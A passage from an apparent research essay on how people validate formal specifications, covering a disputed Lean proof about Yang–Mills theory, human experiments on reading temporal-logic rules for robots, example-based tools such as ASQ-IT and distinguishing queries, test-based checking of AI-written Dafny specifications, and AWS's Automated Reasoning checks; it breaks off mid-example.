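An earlier project by one of the members illustrates how a true theorem about quantum fields can be too weak. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that a free quantum field in four dimensions satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a list of conditions that a quantum field theory should meet. Particles of a free field never affect each other, so a free field cannot describe the strong nuclear force. Yet a theorem titled "Existence of Yang–Mills theory" could have a formal statement that requires only that some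 four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms, and the free field would be enough to prove it. A reviewer who checked each axiom against a textbook would find nothing wrong, because the fault is a missing condition. This example illustrates the general danger, not the actual gap in OpenAI's theorem.

Finding a missing condition takes knowledge of the subject. The committee included some of the world's most distinguished theoretical physicists and still needed about two weeks. Its members concluded that the hard question for a problem like this is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. *Mint* traces the approach to Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. Formal checks don't cover credit, because a proof checker doesn't use the history of an argument.

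Woit does not accept any of this as a solution to the existence half of the prize problem. He objects to the statement of the theorem, not the validity of its Lean proof. Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem rules out weak existence, or existence by compactness, unless the solver also establishes important properties of the resulting theory by other means. Woit argues that OpenAI's theorem is of this excluded kind.

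One way to construct a quantum field theory is to define approximations on finer and finer grids and take their limit. A compactness argument shows that some selection of the approximations approaches a limit, but it doesn't establish which limit that is or what properties it has. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains one selection that approaches 0 and another that approaches 1. A limit can also lose a property that every approximation has. The numbers 1, ½, ¼, … are all positive, but their limit is 0. Similarly, a limit of approximations to Yang–Mills theory might lack the features that made the approximations interesting, so a solver has to prove that the limit keeps them.

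The committee's statement of 25 November came after Woit's objection but does not address it directly. The closest thing to a reply is the report that the submission passed the stronger tests, which were meant to establish that the theory is Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe, who wrote the description of the problem with Witten, sits on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten called the result a "very important milestone" in *Mint*. These are good reasons to take the result seriously, but they do not settle whether the stronger tests establish the properties that the exclusion requires. Settling that requires comparing the wording of the prize problem with the formal theorem, clause by clause.

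A committee that withholds material during a review prevents other people from finding faults in the statement. On 25 November, after criticism for withholding the proofs, the committee released everything it had, marking the items it had not yet assessed and attaching the problems it already knew about. Its members still thought a short delay was worthwhile so that a proof could appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. Overseers of an AI system will face the same choice if they want outside experts to examine a specification.

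### Proofs that 123 software libraries do not crash

A claim about software can be much easier to state than one about quantum fields. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. According to Nagashima's summary, Rocq checked the proofs, which cover 239 entry points, the places where a program can call a library. Each proof shows that the code does not crash on inputs up to a stated size, under stated assumptions. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

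Anthropic's report, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison is about effort, not the strength of what was proved. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a stronger property than not crashing.

A property as modest as "does not crash" is easier to review because it means nearly the same thing for a library that reads images as for one that unpacks archives, so reviewers do not need a new theory of correct behaviour for each. In principle, a reviewer can examine the definition of a crash once, then look at what changes between libraries: the entry point, the size limit and the assumptions about how the code runs.

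Those items determine how much protection a user gets. If a proof covers files of up to 4,096 bytes and the code has a fault that appears only when a file exceeds 65,536 bytes, the proof is valid but the fault remains. The proofs cover an average of about two entry points per library, so a program may also call an unproved function. Where Claude repaired a bug before proving anything, the guarantee applies only to the repaired version, and someone may still be running the older one.

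A proof about software also depends on assumptions about how the program runs. One of Anthropic's examples is a proof that single-threaded test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time. The theorem does not cover an application that calls the same library from two threads at once, because one thread could change data while the other is reading it. The system model here is a machine model, a formal description of what the chip does with each instruction.

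Anthropic's report says its guarantees are limited by the adequacy of the specifications and machine models. A specification might describe a crash wrongly, as the braking example did with a near obstacle. It might also describe a crash correctly but leave out what users care about most. For example, a library for unpacking archives would never crash if it returned an empty file for every input.

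## Experiments in which people validated robot rules written in temporal logic

A proof checker will not flag a gap like the one that lets the archive library return empty files, so a person has to notice it. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, measured how often people notice such gaps. Participants read short specifications for a robot in a simple game and judged whether the robot would always win if it obeyed them.

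The researchers wrote the specifications in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for rules about how measured quantities, such as position or speed, change over time. STL is related to *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which many robotics systems use and which deals with facts that are true or false at successive moments.

### A rule that a losing robot can obey

STL writes "always" as G, for "globally", and "eventually" as F, for "finally". G[a,b](p) is true if p holds at every step from a to b steps from now, and F[a,b](p) is true if p holds in at least one of those steps. One operator can contain another. G[0,20](F[0,5](p)) means that for every step from now to 20 steps from now, p holds at that step or at least one of the next five.

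In the later of the two experiments, a robot on a grid wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent, who never moves. Suppose the robot starts in column 0 and row 0, the goal is in column 8 and row 0, and the opponent stands in column 4 and row 3. With x for the robot's column and y for its row, its specification might be:

```
G[0,10](y ≤ 1)  and  F[0,30](x = 8 and y = 0)
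```

In words, the robot always stays in row 1 or below from step 0 to step 10, and it reaches the goal at some point in the first 30 steps. This looks sensible. The opponent cannot threaten those rows, and the straight route along row 0 takes only eight steps. But the "always" part stops applying after step 10, and nothing obliges the robot to take the straight route. The following plan obeys the whole specification:

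| Steps | What the robot does | What happens in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Moves back and forth between columns 0 and 1 in row 0 | Nothing |
| 11–14 | Moves along row 0 to column 4 | Nothing |
| 15–16 | Moves up to row 2 | The robot is next to the opponent and loses |
| 17–22 | Moves back down to row 0 and on to column 8 | The robot reaches the goal too late to matter |

The specification is therefore invalid. Changing the 10 to 30 would make it valid, because the robot could then never get near the opponent in time to lose. To find the fault, a reader has to consider a robot that isn't trying to win. One participant in the later experiment did so by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the opponent to catch it.

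### Judging specifications for capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 adults on a game of capture the flag. The blue team has to bring a flag home while avoiding red players, who never move. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal methods groups to recruit experts. Everyone first studied the game and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback.

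Each person then judged 30 cases chosen at random from a set of 60. Each case gave a starting position and a specification, and participants chose one of three answers: the specification guarantees a win, no plan can satisfy it, or it allows a plan that loses. They earned 5 dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorers got another 25 dollars.

The specifications came as raw formulas, English text or decision trees. The English text used words in place of the symbols, put each condition on a separate line and indented nested parts. Many machine learning researchers regard decision trees as easy to understand.

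Average accuracy was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33 per cent. However, half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, but Siu told MIT News (2023) that none was longer than the equivalent of a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

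Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (correlation 0.28), but scores still varied a lot among the 13 who rated themselves as familiar.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about specifications that allowed a loss, and both differences were statistically significant. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. With the specification above, such a person would find the straight route along row 0 and answer "valid". This bias towards accepting is the worst kind for an overseer, because it leads them to accept the specifications they most need to reject.

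Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to help in spotting these errors. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. For someone who commissions a review, the expert's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the review is correct.

### Claims of interpretability that nobody had tested

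Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can understand it. To see what evidence they had, Siu and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, but none used it in the proposed method. None had tested its specifications on anyone but its authors.

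A single database search will have missed some papers, and an untested claim can still be true. Siu's explanation to MIT News is that researchers confuse a precise meaning with one that people can grasp. Most readers can misunderstand a formula even when it has exactly one meaning and a program can work with it reliably.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), published after the survey, still describes temporal logics as "compact and interpretable", shortly before noting that non-experts make mistakes when they write them.

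*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) compared standard LTL with a version that arranges a specification in levels, in a test with 25 participants who had a background in science or engineering. Participants answered faster and more accurately with the layered version, which suggests that format can matter. But the researchers excluded people who did badly on the objective questions and so seemed not to understand temporal logic, so the result doesn't show whether layers help the readers who struggle most.

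### Making people construct example paths

Readers who stop at the first winning plan might do better if they had to work through several. Hurley and colleagues tested this idea, which comes from research on teaching, with 55 adults. They used the game in which a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps, and each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

A control group only read the specifications. The other two groups had to draw paths on the grid before answering. They had to supply three paths that obeyed the specification and won to answer "valid", or one path that obeyed it and lost to answer "invalid". A program checked one group's paths against the specification and rejected any that broke a rule. The other path-drawing group received no such feedback.

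| Group | Participants | Gave up | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent (standard deviation 15 points). Every group did significantly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but differences between groups were not significant. Drawing paths took nearly twice as long, with no clear benefit. The accuracy and times exclude eight people who gave up, and the table omits four others who thought aloud while they worked.

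These groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect of drawing paths with feedback could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The scoring also put the group with feedback at a slight disadvantage. Its members could give up on a question after three rejected paths and guess, which they did on eight of 160 questions, and the researchers counted all these guesses as wrong.

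Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths participants drew broke the specification, so many participants were reasoning about behaviour that the rules did not allow. With feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 paths, but nearly everyone eventually found some that passed. People who drew correct paths were more likely to judge a valid specification correctly, but when the specification was invalid, correct paths were more common among those who judged it wrongly.

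That pattern makes sense given the instructions. In the example above, a participant could draw the straight route along row 0 and two small variations on it. All three obey the specification and win, and the participant then answers "valid". Drawing them has shown that the participant understands the rules, but it has also directed their attention away from the plan that loses. Hurley and colleagues likewise suspect that drawing paths focused people on too small a part of what the specification allowed.

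Some earlier findings did not recur. Participants were about as accurate on invalid specifications as on valid ones, so the bias towards accepting did not appear, though the experiment collected less than a third as many answers. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference, but only seven participants rated theirs above 3 out of 5. Confidence was again a poor guide to correctness. No group was significantly more confident in its correct answers, and people with more experience in science and engineering were more confident even about the questions they got wrong.

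It would be a mistake to read the two averages as progress from 45 to 65 per cent, because the tasks were too different:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Fetch a flag and bring it home | Reach a goal within 30 steps |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
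| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Both experiments came from the same laboratory, and Siu worked on each. No other group appears to have repeated either one.

### How people misread formal notation

Neither experiment recorded exactly what people thought a formula meant, but studies of LTL have. For *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) collected answers from students and researchers over two years and sorted the mistakes into types. LTL has no time bounds, and its operators include "always", "eventually", "until" and "next", which refers to the following moment. The table illustrates four common misreadings with robot examples.

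| Formula | What some readers think it means | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| if obstacle, then brake | Whenever there is an obstacle, the robot brakes | If there is an obstacle at the first moment, the robot brakes at that moment |
| motor on until arrived | The motor switches off on arrival | The motor is on at every moment before arrival and may stay on afterwards |
| motor on until arrived | The robot may keep driving forever | The robot must arrive at some point |
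| eventually always locked | Once the door locks, it stays locked | The door may lock and unlock many times before it stays locked |

The misreading in the first row is particularly dangerous in a safety rule. Without "always", the formula doesn't cover obstacles that appear later, but a reader who assumes the word is there will think the rule is complete. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) report in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* that users of their online tutor got 23 per cent of 2,261 questions wrong, and that the most common type of error was assuming an "always" that wasn't there.

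The English word "until" encourages the misreading in the second row. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about this research, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) compare two sentences. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't suggest that the robot must leave at once. The "until" operator in LTL has one fixed meaning, so translating it into the English word adds ambiguity. This may be one reason the English format did not help in the capture-the-flag experiment.

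A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, added more than 3,000 answers. The table combines both studies. The questions varied between groups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
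| Researchers who had used LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students in a logic course, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Students who had only a textbook to learn from, 2022 | 48% | 66% |
| Researchers surveyed at a temporal logic symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

Every group made more errors writing formulas than reading them. An overseer can now have an AI system write the formulas, but can still misread them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a study of language models that write such formulas, says a central challenge is that non-experts cannot easily tell whether a formula matches the original requirement.

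Similar problems turned up decades ago with Z, a notation for specifying software. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot report four experiments with 120 people who all knew some Z and most of whom had studied logic. One task gave a rule for a nuclear plant which said that if the cooler temperature is above the maximum, the reactor status is not "OK". Participants were told that the status was not "OK" and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the status could have changed for another reason. Concluding that the temperature is above the maximum is therefore invalid, but up to 45 per cent of participants made this kind of error on some tasks of the same form.

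On average, participants answered 79 per cent of such if-then questions correctly when the rules were about shapes and colours, and 90 per cent when they were about realistic systems. In the other experiments, however, people often did better with abstract material. Participants with more years of experience with Z tended to score higher.

In a pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that peer review may miss errors that many people share. Asking a second person to read a specification helps an overseer less if both are likely to misread it in the same way.

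Siu and colleagues also re-examined the LTL data from *Little Tricky Logic*, in which participants judged whether a single run of a system satisfied a formula. Participants did better on this than on whole specifications, but they had more trouble recognising runs that broke the formula than runs that satisfied it. This fits the bias towards accepting, although other features of the questions could also explain it.

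### Would real overseers do better?

Participants in the robot experiments learned STL in a single session, whereas a company would presumably train anyone whose job is to approve specifications. Training helps, since more experienced people did better in the Z experiments and researchers made fewer LTL errors than students. But researchers at a symposium on temporal logic still misread one formula in five, and familiarity gave only a small advantage in capture the flag. Siu and colleagues add that experts in formal methods rarely practise checking specifications by hand. Training in that task might work better than more lessons in logic, but neither experiment included it.

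Courses and tutors may reduce the misreadings. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which players can cast a spell only when a temporal logic formula is true, so they have to learn to read the formulas to win. The paper explains the design but does not measure what players learn.

Results from these games may also not apply to real robots, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that their percentages do. Someone who has worked with aircraft for twenty years knows what tends to go wrong with them, but participants had no such knowledge of the grid. They also had only 67 cents or 2 dollars at stake, and people might be more careful when mistakes have worse consequences. In other respects the games were easier than real reviews, because the specifications were short and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning. An overseer often has to judge a specification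 against an aim that no rule book defines, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", an example from Hurley and colleagues.

A more basic objection is that the task would be hard in any notation. Participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed, and the number of possible plans grows rapidly with each step. Small error rates also add up over a chain of inferences. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants did no better with the English format than with the formula, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the task. So the experiments don't show that people would judge a safety rule more accurately if it were written in ordinary prose.

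These experiments count against relying on people to validate a specification just by reading it. The researchers could state the winning conditions exactly, so a program could have checked the specifications in both games by searching for a plan that obeys the specification and still loses. But the winning conditions stood in for intentions that nobody can write down as exactly, and a program can't search for plans that violate an unstated intention. It can still find unusual behaviour that the specification allows and leave a person to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable.

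Hurley and colleagues similarly propose that software pick out paths that only just satisfy the specification, such as a robot leaving row 1 immediately after step 10 in the example above. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right, since having to choose makes it harder to accept whatever they are shown. Other researchers have built interfaces in which people label examples instead of reading formulas. Hurley and colleagues also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants would do better than experts in logic, because their work involves finding cases that comply with a rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

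## Checking a specification through example behaviour

Someone who misreads a formula may still recognise bad behaviour on sight, so several tools show people example behaviour rather than the formula. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people without training in logic ask when an AI agent does something, and shows them matching video clips. In the main example, the agent is a neural network that drives a car through traffic on a simulated four-lane motorway.

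### From a question to a clip

Early trials with free text, in which the agent played the game Frogger, failed because people typed wishes too vague for a formal system, such as "The Frog can jump longer". ASQ-IT therefore uses drop-down menus, with which the user describes the first frame, the last frame and, optionally, a constraint on what happens in between. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different questions.

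Suppose the user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point no longer has a car ahead. ASQ-IT turns this into a temporal logic formula, with F for "eventually" and G for "always":

```
(lane 1 and behind)  and  F(not behind)  and  F(G(lane 4))
```

A clip has a last frame, so "eventually always in lane 4" means the car is in lane 4 in that frame. Someone who knows the domain writes small programs for the terms "lane 1" and "behind", which compute whether each term applies from the cars' coordinates.

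ASQ-IT then converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads frames one at a time and stores only what the question requires. Here it must store whether a suitable first frame has occurred, whether a frame with no car ahead has followed, and whether the car is now in lane 4. Take this short recording:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
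| Behind another car? | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

ASQ-IT reads forwards until it reaches the end of a matching clip, at frame 6. It then runs a reversed automaton backwards from frame 6 until the frames it has read form a match, at frame 3. The user sees frames 3 to 6, and the search resumes at frame 7. Searching took about 0.2 seconds on average, which was less time than producing the video took.

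### What ASQ-IT's users managed to do

Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. For each, they picked the query that would produce a given clip, the query that fitted a description, or the description that fitted a query. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent answered correctly, and on all six, participants did significantly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

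Two mistakes accounted for about 90 per cent of the wrong answers. Some participants confused "behind" with "in front of". Others misunderstood the constraint on what happens between the first and last frames, and mostly ignored it. That constraint is the part of the query that most resembles a temporal specification.

A separate study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find faults. The researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI watched two videos of the fault and guessed what triggered it. Eight then tested their guesses using ASQ-IT, and the other five did so by watching clips that an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS had selected as important.

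Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five other participants. But four of those five had the right trigger among their initial guesses, compared with two ASQ-IT users. Three of the five then switched to a vaguer answer, and several complained that they couldn't call up the clips they needed to check an idea. ASQ-IT's advantage therefore seems to lie in testing guesses, although the groups are very small. However, one ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

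Another participant added a destination lane to a query to see whether the agent could cope or would crash. The experimenter had to explain that ASQ-IT returns only clips that match the query, so it would never show the agent failing to reach that lane. An overseer could easily make the same mistake by asking for clips in which the car changes lanes safely. The results would look reassuring however many unsafe lane changes the recordings contain.

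### Why they did better than people who judged whole specifications

Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues averaged only 45 per cent, though some were familiar with formal methods. The laypeople in the online study of ASQ-IT did better with no training in logic, so greater expertise is unlikely to explain the difference.

The tasks, however, were very different. An ASQ-IT user can check a clip against a query by looking at its start, its end and one condition in between. A person validating a robot's specification can correctly judge every plan they think of and still get the answer wrong, because they never thought of the losing plan. The earlier data on linear temporal logic fit this pattern, since people did better with single runs.

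ASQ-IT's questions were easier in other ways too. Every query followed the same pattern, whereas the capture-the-flag specifications contained up to 49 symbols, with nested conditions. Participants could also rule out wrong options and keep experimenting with the tool while they answered. With so many differences, the scores can't show how much each difference matters. Nobody in the online study had to decide whether the agent was safe, so its results are not evidence that laypeople can validate a specification with ASQ-IT.

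### Showing people the cases that matter

If people judge single runs well but have trouble finding the revealing one, software can search for it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, from November 2026, describes a program that keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the person's answers so far. There can be millions. The program picks two formulas, finds a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the person whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program discards one without asking.

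The paper's example is a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Its user wants every pickup to be followed by a later delivery, with no other pickup in between, but can't write this in temporal logic. A simplified version with four candidates shows how the questions work:

- **A:** after every pickup there is a delivery, at the same moment or later.
- **B:** after every pickup there is a delivery at some later moment.
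- **C:** after every pickup there is a delivery at the very next moment.
- **D:** after every pickup there is a later delivery, with no other pickup in between.

| Run shown to the user | User's answer | Candidates that disagree with the user | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup, then delivery | acceptable | none | A, B, C, D |
| Pickup and delivery at the same moment | not acceptable | A | B, C, D |
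| Pickup, pickup, delivery | not acceptable | B | C, D |
| Pickup, a moment with no event, delivery | acceptable | C | D |

The first three runs come from the paper, where the full search took 16 labels and a hint. When the program prompted the user for any missing requirement, the user replied that the object should be delivered after a pickup. Without this hint, the search took 20 labels.

The "user" in all these experiments was a program that knew the right formula and never made a mistake. The learner found all 36 target formulas, or equivalents, when it compared all the remaining candidates. This took about 16 labels on average for unrestricted runs and between 12 and 13 in simulated environments such as a taxi game. Real people would make errors, and a single wrong label permanently removes the right formula from the list of candidates. Someone who mislabels one run in 20 has only about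 a 44 per cent chance of getting all 16 labels right. When the learner used wrong hints to exclude candidates, it found the right formula in only 54 to 74 per cent of attempts. Using them only to choose which candidates to compare first did no harm.

The person who understands the application may not be available for a long session of questions. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, therefore generate all the cases in advance. One of their examples concerns a secure laboratory that only researchers may enter. There are four candidate rules:

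1. Every employee has a key, but none has a key to the laboratory.
2. No employee has a key to the laboratory, and employees need not have keys at all.
3. Employees have no keys.
4. Every employee has a key to some other room, and all researchers, but nobody else, have keys to the laboratory.

Two scenarios are enough to choose between the four rules. In the first, an employee has no keys. In the second, an employee has an ordinary key and a researcher has no key to the laboratory. Someone who accepts both scenarios wants rule 2. Someone who rejects only the first wants rule 1, someone who rejects only the second wants rule 3, and someone who rejects both wants rule 4.

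Choosing among N candidate rules takes at least log₂ N cases and at most N − 1. With four candidates and the minimum of two cases, however, every possible pair of answers selects a rule, even if all four are wrong. A few extra cases would give the person a chance to produce a pattern of answers that fits none of the rules, which would reveal that the right one is missing.

The same idea can help people choose between AI-written translations. In an example from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), two translations of a requirement differ only when a program inserts an empty value into a collection. A reader could easily overlook this difference in the formulas, but a question about that case makes it obvious. Here too, a program with access to the right answer stood in for the user.

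### Running a specification against test cases

Test cases can also reveal errors in a single specification. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, tried this with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When one piece of Dafny code calls another, the verifier uses only the called code's specification, not its implementation. It can therefore prove that a test gives the expected result only if the specification guarantees that result.

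One example program looks for a value in a list and returns its position, counting from 0, or −1 if the value is absent. An AI system wrote this specification in one attempt: if the result is −1, the value is not in the list, and if the result is 0 or more, the value is at that position. The program meets this specification, but so would one that always returned −5. In a test, searching the list 3, 2, 1, 3 for the value 2 should give position 1, but the verifier can't prove this because the specification also allows −5. Requiring the result to be at least −1 fixes the problem.

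In another attempt, the AI system added that the result must be the first position where the value occurs. The description didn't require this, but all the ordinary tests still passed. To catch added requirements like this, the researchers used tests that should fail. The value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, so the verifier shouldn't be able to prove that a search for 3 returns 0. If it does, the specification is too strong.

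Faria and colleagues applied the method to 110 short programs, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The AI-written specifications were logically equivalent to experts' specifications in 106 cases. Of the other four, one guaranteed too much and three allowed inputs that the description excluded. Tests that should fail exposed all four problems, and Claude then corrected them. This is a strong result for small textbook programs with good tests. But the researchers already had the correct specifications, so the study doesn't show how many errors an overseer's own tests would catch.

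Specifications can be much worse when only a verifier checks them. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined specifications that AI models, many of them older or fairly small, had written for Java programs. Of the specifications the verifier accepted, 22.7 per cent placed no condition on the program's result. Only 35.6 per cent both held for most valid runs and rejected most wrong results. One program swaps capital and small letters, but its specification required only that a small letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it.

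When coding agents received separate test scores for the conditions on inputs and on results, they wrote better specifications, and the improvement held on tests they had not seen. However, the expected results came from running a reference version of each program, so if that version is wrong, the tests are too. Software can propose test cases, as Amazon's tool for checking chatbot answers does, but a person who knows what the system is for still has to decide which results are right.

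An overseer could use the same technique on the earlier theorem about braking, in which no distance counted as near. A test that an obstacle 20 metres away counts as near would have failed immediately.

### Drawing every allowed run at once

In *What's in a Name?*, Li, Gurushankar and colleagues consider sets of good and bad examples insufficient for understanding a temporal logic formula. Their tool, ltl2timeline, instead draws a picture of all the runs that the formula allows. It turns the formula into an automaton, converts the automaton into a pattern of repeated steps, simplifies the pattern and draws it. Each node is one moment, parallel lines are alternatives, and a grey box contains a part that repeats forever.

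Timelines could help with the common error of assuming an "always" that isn't in the formula. Written as text, with square brackets for the moments, the drawings for two braking rules would look roughly like this:

```
if obstacle, then brake:
start → [no obstacle, or brake] → [anything] forever

always (if obstacle, then brake):
start → [no obstacle, or brake] forever
```

The word "anything" makes it plain that the rule without "always" stops applying after the first moment.

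Li and colleagues prove that the drawings match the formulas and demonstrate the tool on formulas from industrial projects. Their listed contributions do not include a test with readers. A new format may not help, since decision trees made no significant difference in capture the flag. A formula also has no standard simplest drawing, so a complicated rule can produce a complicated picture.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* recommends timelines for checking AI-written formulas. One of its requirements allows an operator to override an automatic setting except under two special conditions. Only 17 per cent of the formulas that six language models wrote for this requirement were correct. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition applied, but didn't forbid it when one did. A timeline of this formula would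 include the behaviour the requirement forbids, but the reader would have to notice that a restriction was missing. A single run in which the operator uses the override under one of the special conditions would show the reader the problem directly.

### What good examples cannot rule out

ASQ-IT searches recordings, so an empty result means only that the behaviour does not occur in them. If a car does something dangerous in one drive out of a million, a library of 10,000 independent drives has about a 99 per cent chance of not containing it.

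Random tests of a specification have the same weakness. If a formula gives the wrong verdict on more than 5 per cent of runs, the chance that 60 random runs include no errors is below 5 per cent. Reaching the same confidence about an error rate of one in a million takes about three million runs. Even then, the result applies only to the mix of situations from which the tests were drawn.

In the study of distinguishing queries, a version of the program that compared fewer candidates sometimes settled on a wrong formula. In the simulated environments, 60 random tests caught only 3 of 135 such errors, and 300 tests caught 21. The remaining errors affected at most 0.2 per cent of random runs. The version that compared all the candidates found the right formula every time with only a few more questions, because it searched for disagreements instead of relying on chance to reveal them.

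That guarantee covers only the formulas on the program's list and the events it can describe. The delivery robot's runs list only pickups and deliveries, so if the robot drops an object or delivers it to the wrong person, the user sees the same sequence as in a perfect delivery and has no reason to object. Video is better in this respect, since a person watching an ASQ-IT clip can see that the car is going too fast even though the menus have no entry for speed.

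A simulator restricts the examples further. In the taxi game, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is eventually picked up and later delivered" are equivalent because the game doesn't allow a delivery without a pickup. No question about the game can therefore reveal which rule the user meant. In a real taxi, a faulty sensor could report a delivery when nobody had got in, which would satisfy the first rule and break the second.

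Other methods cover far more than a sample. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts tests with bounded model checking, which examines every possible run of a program up to a fixed length and returns a counterexample if a run breaks a given property. This method could find the one dangerous drive in a million if the drive fell within that limit and the model of the car were accurate, but someone would first have to write down what counts as dangerous.

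## Amazon's tool for checking chatbot answers against formal rules

Many companies already have the rules their chatbots should follow written in ordinary language in staff handbooks, refund policies and lending guidelines. In August 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, released Automated Reasoning checks, a tool that turns such documents into formal rules and compares a chatbot's answers with them. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications built on language models. AWS intends the tool for fields such as finance, healthcare and human resources, where the people who know the rules usually have no training in logic.

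The tool checks one answer at a time and proves nothing about the chatbot as a whole. The formal argument is that the answer follows from the rules and the facts in the conversation. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the tool returns a verdict but doesn't block answers. Software run by the company using the tool then shows the answer, rewrites it or asks the user for more information.

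### From a handbook to formal rules

A language model first turns the document into variables and rules. A variable stands for something the document mentions, such as length of service, and has a name, a type and a description in plain language. A rule states how variables are related, usually in the form "if …, then …". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
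```

The symbol `=>` means "if …, then …", and each operator comes before the items it applies to. The rule means that an employee who works full time and has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave.

A person then reviews the rules, using a structured English version if they can't read the notation. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper mostly by Amazon staff, An, Bayless and colleagues explain that fixed templates produce this English text, so a language model can't introduce new errors at this step.

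Once the chatbot is in use, three language models separately translate each question and answer into the same variables. They separate *premises*, the facts assumed in the conversation, from *claims*, the statements to check. A solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree before the solver compares the claims with the rules. The process takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

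### A leave policy with two rules

Suppose a handbook states that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave, and that part-time employees are not eligible. The formal version has two rules:

```
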